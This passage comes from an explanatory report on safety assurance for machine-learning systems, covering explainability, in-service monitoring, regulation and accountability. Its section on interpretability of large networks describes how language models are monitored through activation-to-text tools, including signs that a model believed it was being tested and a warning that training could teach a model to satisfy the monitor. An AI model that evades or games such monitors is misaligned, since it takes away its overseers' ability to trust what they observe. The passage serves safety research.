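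EASA's next five objectives require the system to indicate its confidence in each output, monitor its inputs, outputs and confidence against set limits, and make the results available for recording. These objectives have little to do with the reasons for an output, so a detector that depended on tyre marks could meet all five. EASA also considers explainability impractical without learning assurance, so explanations cannot replace the evidence about data and testing.

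### How the methods work

*Feature attribution* gives each part of the input a share of the credit for an output. One widely used version borrows *Shapley values* from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector's confidence in a runway is 0.1 when neither the threshold stripes nor the tyre marks are visible. It is 0.3 with only the stripes, 0.5 with only the tyre marks and 0.9 with both. The credit for each feature depends on which one appears first, so the method averages over the possible orders:

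| Order | Added by stripes | Added by tyre marks |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Tyre marks first | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The two values add up to 0.8, which is the full rise in confidence from 0.1 to 0.9. They would worry Cappi and colleagues, who want the network to work without tyre marks.

With 25 features there are about 34 million combinations, so practical tools estimate the values from a sample. They also need a way to make a feature "absent". Painting grey over the tyre marks, for example, may create an image unlike any in the training data, and the network may respond to the grey patch itself. Replacing the marks with something else can give different values.

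A *saliency map* highlights the pixels that matter most to an output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradients can miss important features. Suppose a network adds two signals but caps the total at 1, and both signals are at 1. A slight change in either leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero, even though the output would fall to zero if both signals were zero. The DeepLIFT method avoids this by comparing the input with a reference. If both signals are zero in the reference, each gets a credit of 0.5.

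A *counterfactual* is a changed version of the input that produces a different output. If a detector missed the runway in an image, a counterfactual might be the same image with slightly more contrast. Programs that search for counterfactuals look for changes that are small, few and physically possible, and often offer several alternatives.

*Concept-based* methods test whether a network is sensitive to a concept that people can name. In TCAV, engineers collect images with and without tyre marks and record the values each image produces in one of the network's internal layers. They fit a boundary between the two groups and take the direction across it as the direction of "more tyre marks". They then calculate the share of runway images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's confidence that the image shows a runway. If the share is 90 per cent, compared with about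 half for random directions, the network is probably sensitive to tyre marks.

The boundary alone would not show this, because a layer can contain information about tyre marks that the rest of the network ignores. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that such probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. Engineers can test more directly whether the tyre marks affect the prediction by removing them from an image and measuring how far the predicted corners move.

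Instead of explaining a model afterwards, developers can use one that people can read. Rich Caruana and colleagues gave the standard example in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern held in the data because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed such patients. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers rejected it because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody could see.

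Caruana's team later built an additive model, which calculates risk as a sum of curves, mostly one for each feature. Doctors can look at the asthma term and correct it. Nobody has a readable formula for how the runway detector gets from pixels to corners, but keeping the geometric pose estimator separate from the network lets engineers inspect at least that part of the calculation.

### When to take a patient off a ventilator

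*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) describes a detailed attempt to include explanations in a safety case. Its example is a convolutional neural network, trained on hospital records, that uses 25 features to predict whether an intensive care patient will be ready within the next hour to have the breathing tube removed. Doctors who remove the tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long causes the patient more discomfort and prolongs the risk of pneumonia.

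The researchers measured performance by how often the model gives a patient who is ready a higher readiness score than one who is not. The network achieved 0.923 and logistic regression, a readable method, achieved 0.827. Out of 100 such pairs of patients, the network would put about 8 in the wrong order and logistic regression about 17. Because of this gap, the researchers chose a network and explained it afterwards.

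They first used explanations to choose the training data. Some patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too soon. Jia and colleagues trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained without them correctly advised keeping the tube in. To find which training cases had misled the other network, they used *influence functions*, which estimate the effect of giving one training case *z* slightly more weight on the error for a test case *t*:

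influence = −∇L(*t*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here ∇L(*z*) is the direction of parameter change that most quickly increases the network's error on case *z*, and H describes how sharply the total training error curves. If reducing the error on *z* and reducing the error on *t* would change the parameters in similar directions, the influence is negative, meaning that giving *z* more weight in training reduces the error on *t*. The formula avoids retraining the network once for every patient.

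Three of the 15 most harmful training cases were patients who had needed the tube again. Among the influential patients of this kind, more were harmful than helpful, so the researchers left the whole group out. This reasonably supports a suspicion they already had, but the evidence concerns only one test patient, and overall accuracy hardly differed between the two networks. The figure of three in 15 is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all training patients belonged to the group.

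Next they used DeepLIFT to rank the 25 features by their average importance over the whole data set. A scale of sedation and agitation came first, followed by the oxygen content of the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. Clinicians and the medical literature supported the ranking.

Finally, Jia and colleagues generated three counterfactuals for a 78-year-old woman whom the network had advised keeping on the ventilator. Each changed at least five features to reverse the advice, and they took this as a sign that her prediction was robust. But a better search might find a way to reverse it with only two changes. To rule that out, engineers need a proof of the kind that formal verification provides. The researchers also say that one patient is not enough to show that the model is robust.

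The top goal of their safety argument, drawn in goal structuring notation, is that the model meets its requirement for timely removal of the tube. The influence results support a goal about training. The feature ranking and the counterfactuals support two goals under clinical validation, and each comes with a further goal that the choice of explanation method was reasonable. Test scores, rather than explanations, support the goal about measured performance. Jia and colleagues say that this evidence would not justify using the network on patients, and that clinical trials will often be necessary.

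### Does the explanation match the network?

A safety argument that uses explanations to support claims about a network's behavior on untested inputs depends on three premises: the explanation is faithful to the network, the reasons it shows are the right ones, and the same reasons will determine the network's output on new inputs.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change as the learning is erased. Maps from simple gradients and Grad-CAM did, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same after the later layers had become random. The researchers also compared these maps with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which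 gave the networks nothing sensible to learn. Some methods still outlined the object, much as a program that only detects edges would, and those outlines look like good explanations to a person.

Passing shows only that a map depends on the network, not that it marks the pixels the network relies on. Jia and colleagues cite a later comparison in which Grad-CAM again did well but simple gradients did not stand out. They also note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of an explanation.

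In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued more generally that an explanation produced afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the network completely, people could use the explanation and discard the network. Safety arguments are especially vulnerable to this problem. Suppose a simple model used to explain the runway detector agrees with it on 99 per cent of images, and the detector makes dangerous errors on 1 in 1,000. All of those errors could be in the 1 per cent of images where the two disagree.

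Rudin recommends readable models for high-stakes decisions. She disputes that they are usually less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. The ventilator study is a partial counterexample, since its network clearly outperformed logistic regression and a decision tree, but it was not compared with an additive model like Caruana's. Jia and colleagues accept that a readable model is the better choice when it performs about as well. For camera images, the only alternative to a network is often no component at all, and Rudin's objection then limits what the network's makers may claim.

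### Right reasons, and reasons that carry over

Even a faithful explanation only describes what the network does. People have to supply a separate standard for judging that behaviour, such as Cappi and colleagues' list of runway features or a hospital's checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

Agreement with such a standard can be misleading. In the ventilator study, the third most important feature was the ventilator's mode, which staff choose. Jia and colleagues reasonably point out that some modes do not suit patients who breathe for themselves. Staff may also change the mode because they already plan to remove the tube. The network could then be detecting the doctors' decision as well as the patient's condition, and the feature ranking would look the same either way. Such a network might predict well at the hospital that supplied its data but poorly at one where staff change the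 mode later.

Engineers also tend to find only the faulty reasoning they already suspect. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted shortcuts in images, then tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal them. The methods could help people who already knew what the shortcut was, but were unreliable for people who did not. An engineer who has never considered that a runway detector might rely on tyre marks may look at a highlighted patch of runway and conclude that the detector is working properly.

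A detector that uses the right features on tested images may still fail on new ones. It may rely on the threshold stripes, as its makers intended, but snow may cover the stripes at the next airport. It might also use the stripes when they are large but some other cue from several kilometres away, where the stripes are too small to see. An explanation of the detector's output on one image applies to that image and perhaps to others much like it. To extend it to the whole ODD, engineers have to sample the ODD, which brings back the difficulties of testing, including the shortage of independent airports.

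### What explanations do to operators

An operator only has to decide whether to act on the current output. In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some cases included an AI model's diagnoses, and some of these models were deliberately biased, for example to always diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

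| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73 per cent |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which gave the clinicians a clue that something was wrong. But the gain was only about two points, which could have been due to chance, and the harm from the biased models was still far greater than the benefit from the standard ones.

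Readable models can have the same problem. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Participants who could see the workings of a two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But they were no more likely to follow it when that would have helped them, and seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large errors on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected information overload.

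Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. Across five studies, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much less work than solving the maze alone. An outline of the detected runway, drawn over the outside view, could give a landing crew a similar check. A pilot could see at once in clear air if the outline lay on a road, but would have nothing to compare it with in cloud, where the crew needs the detector most.

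Counterfactuals carry a different risk for operators. Jia and colleagues suggest that these explanations could draw a doctor's attention to what has to change before a patient is ready. But all three counterfactuals for the 78-year-old woman halved one airway pressure, a ventilator setting. Turning it down would push the network towards "ready" even if she could breathe no better. The researchers leave the plan to the clinician's judgement, but the clinician would have to know that a counterfactual shows what would change the network's output, not necessarily what would make the patient ready.

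### After an accident

Investigators have months to work. If they have the recorded image and the exact version of the network, they can rerun the network on that image as often as they like, removing one feature at a time to see when the error disappears. A saliency map can suggest which feature to remove first. For this purpose, the explanation only needs to apply to that image.

An investigation requires the right recordings. EASA distinguishes data for investigations, such as that from crash-protected flight recorders, from data that operators and makers collect to monitor the system in daily use. A record of the predicted corners and a confidence score would show that the detector was wrong, but investigators would need the images to run it again. The 800 colour frames of one approach, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, take up about 2.5 gigabytes without compression.

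How well investigators can explain a failure also depends on the system's design. The NTSB could build a timeline of the Tempe crash in tenths of a second because Uber's software logged a label and a predicted path for each object. An end-to-end network need not produce labels or predicted paths. Without them, investigators would have to infer from experiments how the network interpreted each object.

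### Reading large networks in late 2026

All these methods examine the network from outside or sample it at a few points. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out the network's calculation by finding the parts that represent particular things and tracing how they combine. Valentin and colleagues applied it to a landing network, but most of the research concerns language models, which are far larger.

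Two leading interpretability teams have given up fully understanding AI models as their main near-term goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic had already acknowledged that one of its tracing methods captured only a fraction of the model's calculation, even for short, simple prompts.

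One reason for the change is that a language model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to how it reached its answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic therefore wants to inspect the model's internal values directly. It already runs production monitors built on tools that translate those values into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence.

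*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translation tool. One copy of the language model learns to turn a set of internal values into text, and a second copy learns to rebuild the values from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the text has to carry information about the values. Training does not explicitly reward the text for being faithful or even readable.

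The tool was still useful before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, when it helped researchers trace unexpected replies in Russian to malformed training data. It also produced signs that the model believed it was being tested, even when the model had not written this, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that the tool's translations can contain false claims and change with the layer it reads. It also warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking translations could teach the model to satisfy the tool. The method starts from copies of a model that can already write, so it does not transfer directly to a network that outputs only the position of four corners.

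Image networks may be easier to interpret than researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examines InceptionV1, an early image model in which many units seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He argues that ordinary design problems and weak tools caused much of the confusion. After improving the design while keeping the model's size and training data the same, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the units in the last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, and calls his account a working hypothesis. If it holds for runway detectors, engineers would be much more likely to notice a unit that responds to tyre marks. They would still have to show how thousands of interpretable units act together in haze.

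### What a partial explanation can refute

These weaknesses matter mainly when explanations are used to establish that a network is safe. Refuting a claim takes much less evidence. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that the detector does not need tyre marks. A saliency map highlights the marks on one image, so an engineer removes them and the predicted corners move by 30 pixels. This experiment shows that the claim is false, even if the map was wrong about every other image, because the map only suggested what to test.

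The same search is much weaker support when it finds nothing. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is hopeful that interpretability can demonstrate that a model has harmful aims but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". How little depends on how often the search succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a detector relies on a dangerous shortcut, and that assessors find half of all such shortcuts. If they find none, the chance that one exists falls only to:

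(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11 per cent

If they found 90 per cent of shortcuts, it would fall to 2.4 per cent. EASA's wish for explanations to help show that there is no unintended behaviour therefore makes sense only if somebody measures how often the search succeeds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do something like this for language models by having AI agents investigate a model that its developers had deliberately made misbehave.

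The makers of a runway detector could train 20 extra detectors with planted shortcuts, mix them with clean ones and give them to assessors without saying which are which. If the assessors found all 20, they might still miss up to 14 per cent of similar shortcuts, at 95 per cent confidence. If they then searched the real detector and found nothing, the 20 per cent chance that it has a shortcut would fall to about 3 per cent, provided that real shortcuts are no harder to find than planted ones.

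## Checking the safety argument against experience in service

Premise 6 is that everything the makers established before approval stays true in service. A runtime monitor cannot check this, because it evaluates one image or a few seconds of operation and has to act at once. *In-service validation* examines a whole fleet over months to find out whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold.

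Suppose that a monitor rejects any runway position that differs from GPS by more than 50 metres, and that the average difference was 5 metres at approval (these numbers are invented). If camera lenses slowly cloud over and the average rises to 15 metres over two years, the monitor may never raise an alarm. An engineer who compares landings across the fleet would see the trend and could have the lenses replaced before errors reach 50 metres.

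### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products first published in 2020, makes such measurements a formal part of the safety case. A *safety performance indicator* is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt. Average journey time, for example, is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

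Suppose a safety case for a robotaxi includes the claim that the car passes closer than one metre to a pedestrian on at most 1 in 100,000 passes. A fleet of 500 cars, each passing 200 pedestrians a day, makes 3 million passes in 30 days, so the claim allows 30 violations. A fleet exactly at the limit would exceed 30 in nearly half of all months by chance. The makers therefore set the threshold at 40, which such a fleet would reach in about one month in 20.

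In one month, the cars record 48 violations, or 1.6 per 100,000 passes. If the claim were true, a count that high would occur at most about once in 700 months. The claim about the gap is therefore probably false, but the count does not show why. The claim may rest on three others: that the car locates pedestrians to within 20 centimetres, that it plans a gap of 1.3 metres, and that people rarely step towards a passing car. If 35 of the 48 recordings show people stepping off the kerb at tram stops, the third claim is the weak one, and retraining the perception network would not help.

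The measurement can also be wrong. If a car judges a pedestrian to be half a metre farther away than they are, it will record a safe gap, and if it misses the pedestrian, it will record no pass. The indicator needs a source of information other than the perception it checks, such as human review of a random sample of recordings.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Engineers finish most safety cases before approval and revise them occasionally. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed *dynamic safety cases*, in which engineers link claims to data from operation. The engineers identify the most uncertain claims, monitor the relevant quantities, analyse what a change means for the argument and respond by changing the system or the safety case.

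Few organisations seem to use experience in service to update their safety arguments. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how developers put principles such as safety and accountability into practice in working machine-learning systems. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic operation. The tools rarely linked warnings from a running system to the record of how developers built it, the people responsible and the evidence regulators require.

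Monitoring for dynamic safety cases also tends to report only whether a limit has been broken. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a way to calculate how far the evidence supports a claim in each kind of situation. Engineers divide the ODD into situations, such as "foggy, at dawn or dusk", and count how often the component succeeds and fails in each. The evidence can come from tests or from *shadow mode*, in which the component runs in a real vehicle without controlling it.

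For each situation, CUBICS turns *r* successes and *s* failures into three numbers that add up to 1:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence, and it shrinks as cases accumulate. The estimated chance of success is the belief plus half the uncertainty, unless engineers have a reason to choose a different share. If a detector finds 5 people in fog and misses 17, belief is 5/24 and uncertainty is 2/24, so the estimate is 5/24 + 1/24, or 25 per cent.

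A vehicle may not be able to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns a probability of 80 per cent to clear weather and 20 per cent to fog when a failure occurs, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for clear weather and 0.2 to the count for fog. Finally, CUBICS weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs and combines them into an overall figure.

The researchers first simulated 5,000 cycles of operation in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates converged on the true rates, and uncertainty stayed higher for rare situations. They then applied the method to an object detector, YOLOv12, and a public set of 10,000 labelled road images. These are some of the results for detecting people:

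| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated chance of finding a person | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure of 65.3 per cent does not show the poor result in fog. Combining the situations gives the same figure with about 21 times as much uncertainty, though the uncertainty is still very small, at 0.0017. The separate estimates are more useful because they can help engineers decide where to collect data or restrict the ODD. However, the 22 people in fog may have appeared in only a few images, which would make the evidence weaker than the count suggests. The result in clear daylight was no better than the average, so weather and time of day explain few of the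 misses. Distance might explain more, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that missing a person nearby is more serious than missing one far away.

Dividing each failure according to the weather forecast alone also obscures the differences that CUBICS is meant to reveal. Suppose the detector fails in 1 per cent of cases in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog. If the vehicle puts the chance of fog at 20 per cent and the detector then fails, the failure is evidence of fog and raises that chance to about 93 per cent. CUBICS would still assign only 20 per cent of the failure to fog. When the researchers deliberately assigned results from clear days to foggy days, the estimate for fog became too optimistic.

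Using the method on a fleet would raise two further difficulties. A car in shadow mode does not have the correct answers that came with the test images. Each added condition also multiplies the number of situations, as with the combinations of bands in the landing cone, so most situations would have hardly any data.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

CUBICS gives old and new evidence equal weight, which is a problem when the component changes. Suppose a detector failed in 1 per cent of 100,000 recorded cases, and an update then raises its failure rate to 5 per cent. After another 10,000 cases, the combined records contain 1,500 failures in 110,000 cases, or 1.4 per cent. Herd and colleagues recognise that outdated evidence can make the estimate overconfident, and suggest that future versions of CUBICS give it less weight. Engineers know when an update was made, so they can start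 a new count from that date and separately justify any old evidence they want to keep.

Engineers can keep some of the evidence from service when a new version of the network replaces the old one. Records of how often fog occurs or how quickly crews respond do not depend on the network's parameters, though crews may behave differently if the new version gives more alarms. Engineers can also run a new runway detector on recordings of old approaches, since the detector's output does not affect what the camera recorded on a flight that pilots controlled. This gives an error rate for the new version within hours, provided that the developers did not train it on the same recordings. Replaying recordings is much less informative for software that drives a car, because if the new version would have braked earlier, the recording does not show how the traffic behind would have reacted.

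An update can also invalidate the protection around the network. For example, retraining changes the network's internal values, so engineers would have to rebuild the boxes in Dario and colleagues' model monitor.

A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to accept a *predetermined change control plan* for changes the maker can foresee, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

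How well this protects patients depends on the acceptance criteria. The ventilator network that Jia and colleagues studied put 92 of 100 pairs of patients in the right order. If a plan allowed each version to be one point worse than the last, ten updates could reduce that to 82, about the level of the simple model the researchers had rejected. A fixed minimum would prevent this decline. A plan also covers only changes that somebody foresaw, which rarely include the repair of an unexpected fault.

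### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus. By then Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were driving about 2 million more each week. The agency inferred from these figures that similar incidents had probably happened before.

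The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars by late November, about three months into the school year. The district told Waymo that five of them happened in November, after the company had reported changing its software to address the problem. In December, Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received new software by 17 November. The district reported more violations after that date, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

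These records were enough to refute a claim that the cars stop for school buses, without any evidence of injuries. They also allowed a quick check of the repair. If nothing had improved from the earlier rate of about one and a half violations a week, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of two weeks of school without one. The violations reported after the update were early evidence that at least part of the problem remained.

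Outsiders supplied much of this evidence. A car that fails to recognise a bus's signals may not log a violation, so a company that relies only on its cars' own records could miss the whole pattern.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules on self-driving vehicles, with nearly identical requirements under two international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition. Members of the 1998 agreement include the United States, Canada and China, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports.

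News reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave roughly one month from the vote, while CTV News quoted an official who expected January 2027. For Regulation No. 185, the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives members six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them have objected by then, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force the same day, so it can be expected to take effect at the end of January 2027. With 62 members, it would take 13 objections to stop it, and those that took part in the June vote were unanimous.

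Under the 1998 agreement, by contrast, a vote establishes the regulation internationally, and each member is then expected to start bringing all or part of it into national law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains. A member that decides it cannot do so must tell the forum why. A carmaker in the United States therefore has no new duty until American law changes.

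Both sets of rules depend less on fixed tests with pass marks than on three other requirements, as Japan's representative told the forum in March, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, describes them:

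- A *safety management system* governs how the manufacturer handles safety from development until after the vehicles are on the road. Auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically.
- The *safety case* has to show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. It covers the ODD, the hazards and the results of simulation, track tests and road tests.
- *In-service monitoring and reporting* requires the manufacturer to watch how its vehicles perform, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to revise its account of the hazards.

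Vehicles must also store safety-related data so that authorities can retrieve it. Together, these duties legally require a basic version of the dynamic safety case wherever the rules apply. But the draft set no numerical performance requirements, so each manufacturer has to propose and defend its own figures, such as for the gap to pedestrians. This flexibility suits a technology whose risks vary from city to city, but two companies could set very different thresholds for the same claim.

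A separate guidance document is meant to make practice more uniform. Its drafts include reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences, but it creates no new obligations, and the forum will not vote on it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). One passage proposed by SAE would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports this. This is sensible for minor faults, but the frequency of a rare and serious fault may not yet be known.

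Work on the rules continues. The subjects the drafting group marked for further work in May include system updates and the practical side of in-service monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which catalogues the forum's papers. GlobalAutoRegs also shows that in October the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Japan asked the group to consider whether end-to-end networks need their own requirements, partly because their failures are hard to investigate.

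### Rare hazards and near misses

The makers of a vehicle fleet may not discover a rare hazard until it injures somebody. Suppose a flaw creates a dangerous situation once in 10 million miles, and one such situation in 20 injures a person. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week will meet the situation every five weeks on average. If its makers learn only from injuries, they will wait almost two years on average for the first one. If they can recognise the situation even when nobody is injured, they could have three examples within about four months. If the repair then takes another five weeks, the chance that somebody is injured before it arrives is still about 19 per cent.

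The faster method depends on recognising near misses. GlobalAutoRegs summarises evidence on this that the European Commission presented to the UN drafting group in October 2026. The evidence distinguishes *lagging indicators*, such as crashes and injuries, from *leading indicators*, such as near misses and risky behaviour. The researchers tested several indicators on an American collection of driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They measured how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883. Time to collision, the time two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed course or speed, scored 0.832.

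A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash is rated more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. That is good enough to follow trends across a fleet but too weak to identify individual dangers, because a threshold that caught 80 per cent of crashes might also flag 20 per cent of ordinary driving. The records also come from human drivers, and a learned component may fail without following anyone too closely, as the Waymo cars did when they passed school buses.

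Near misses are most informative when a system has several layers of protection, because each layer produces its own record. In the earlier runway example, the detector makes a sustained error on 1 approach in 1,000, and the monitor and crew each miss 1 in 100 of the errors that reach them. An airline group with 100 aircraft makes about 146,000 approaches a year, so it would see about 146 detector errors a year. One or two of these would get past the monitor, and about one every 68 years would also get past the crew. The group could check the detector's error rate within months and roughly estimate the monitor's miss rate within a few years.

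Ten years of service would barely test the crew's figure. About 15 errors would reach the crew in that time, and even if the crew caught all 15, the true share they miss could be as high as 18 per cent. If airlines pooled records from 10,000 such aircraft, they would have enough cases in about two years to support a figure of 1 in 100, as long as nobody changed the detector, the monitor or the crews' training in the meantime.

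Even a clear near miss helps only if somebody reports it fully and acts in time. On 28 October 2018, MCAS pushed down the nose of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log left out important details, including that they had switched off the trim. The aircraft crashed the next morning, killing 189 people. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a fix, the worldwide fleet could suffer about 15 more such crashes over its life. The fleet kept flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019.

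## Who is accountable for which part of the system

Lessons from the Lion Air near miss could have saved the next day's passengers only if someone with a duty to act had received a full account of it. Each of the six premises of a safety argument needs an owner who receives full reports of problems with it and has a duty to act on them. *Accountability* is the duty of an identified person or organisation to answer for a decision or outcome and bear its consequences. People often call this responsibility, but that word has several other meanings, which people tend to confuse when they argue after an accident.

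### Four kinds of responsibility

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be an AI system, a person or an institution. The occurrence can be an output of the AI system, something that people decided, did or failed to do, or a consequence such as a collision. Following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, they distinguish four kinds of responsibility:

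| Kind | Meaning | Conditions | Example for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The actor helped to bring the outcome about | The actor's part was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were enough | The network that reported a wrong position, and the engineer who set the monitor's threshold too loosely |
| Role | The actor's position carries tasks or duties | The duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict with other duties | The airline's mechanics have to keep the camera lens clean |
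| Moral | The outcome reflects the actor's own choice | The actor caused it, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the result; blame also requires falling short of a moral duty or standard of care | A manager who ignored reports of wrong positions |
| Legal liability | A court can punish the actor or make it pay | They vary; negligence requires a duty of care, a breach, harm that the breach caused, and harm within the scope of the duty | The maker who pays an injured passenger |

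The causal condition is more precise than the everyday test, under which something is a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. Suppose the runway monitor has both a wrong setting and a broken wire, either of which alone would have silenced its alarm. Fixing only one would not have prevented the accident, so neither is a cause under the everyday test. Under Porter and colleagues' condition, both are. The wrong setting, a wrong position and a crew in cloud were together enough for an accident, and the setting was a necessary part of that set, as the broken wire was of a similar set.

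A person must be a cause of harm to be morally to blame for it, and usually to be legally liable, but being a cause is never enough for blame. Porter and colleagues note that NHS England, which runs England's public hospitals, tells investigators in its guidance to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. It is better to keep causal responsibility separate from moral and legal responsibility, because preventing the next accident requires studying what caused the last one. An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues exclude it from moral and legal duties because it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system treats it as a person.

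Accountability differs from all four. European aviation rules require an airline to appoint an *accountable manager*, who has the authority to make sure that the airline can pay for and carry out what the rules demand. That manager has to answer for a landing accident even if somebody else caused it, and may turn out to deserve no blame. The appointment also settles who must answer before anything has gone wrong. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" more narrowly, for actors who deserve blame.)

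### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines break the traditional link between making or operating a machine and answering for what it does. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know what it will do and control it.
2. Neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine have that knowledge and control.
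3. Nobody is therefore responsible for the harm it causes.

He considered it unrealistic to give such machines up, and thought that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap.

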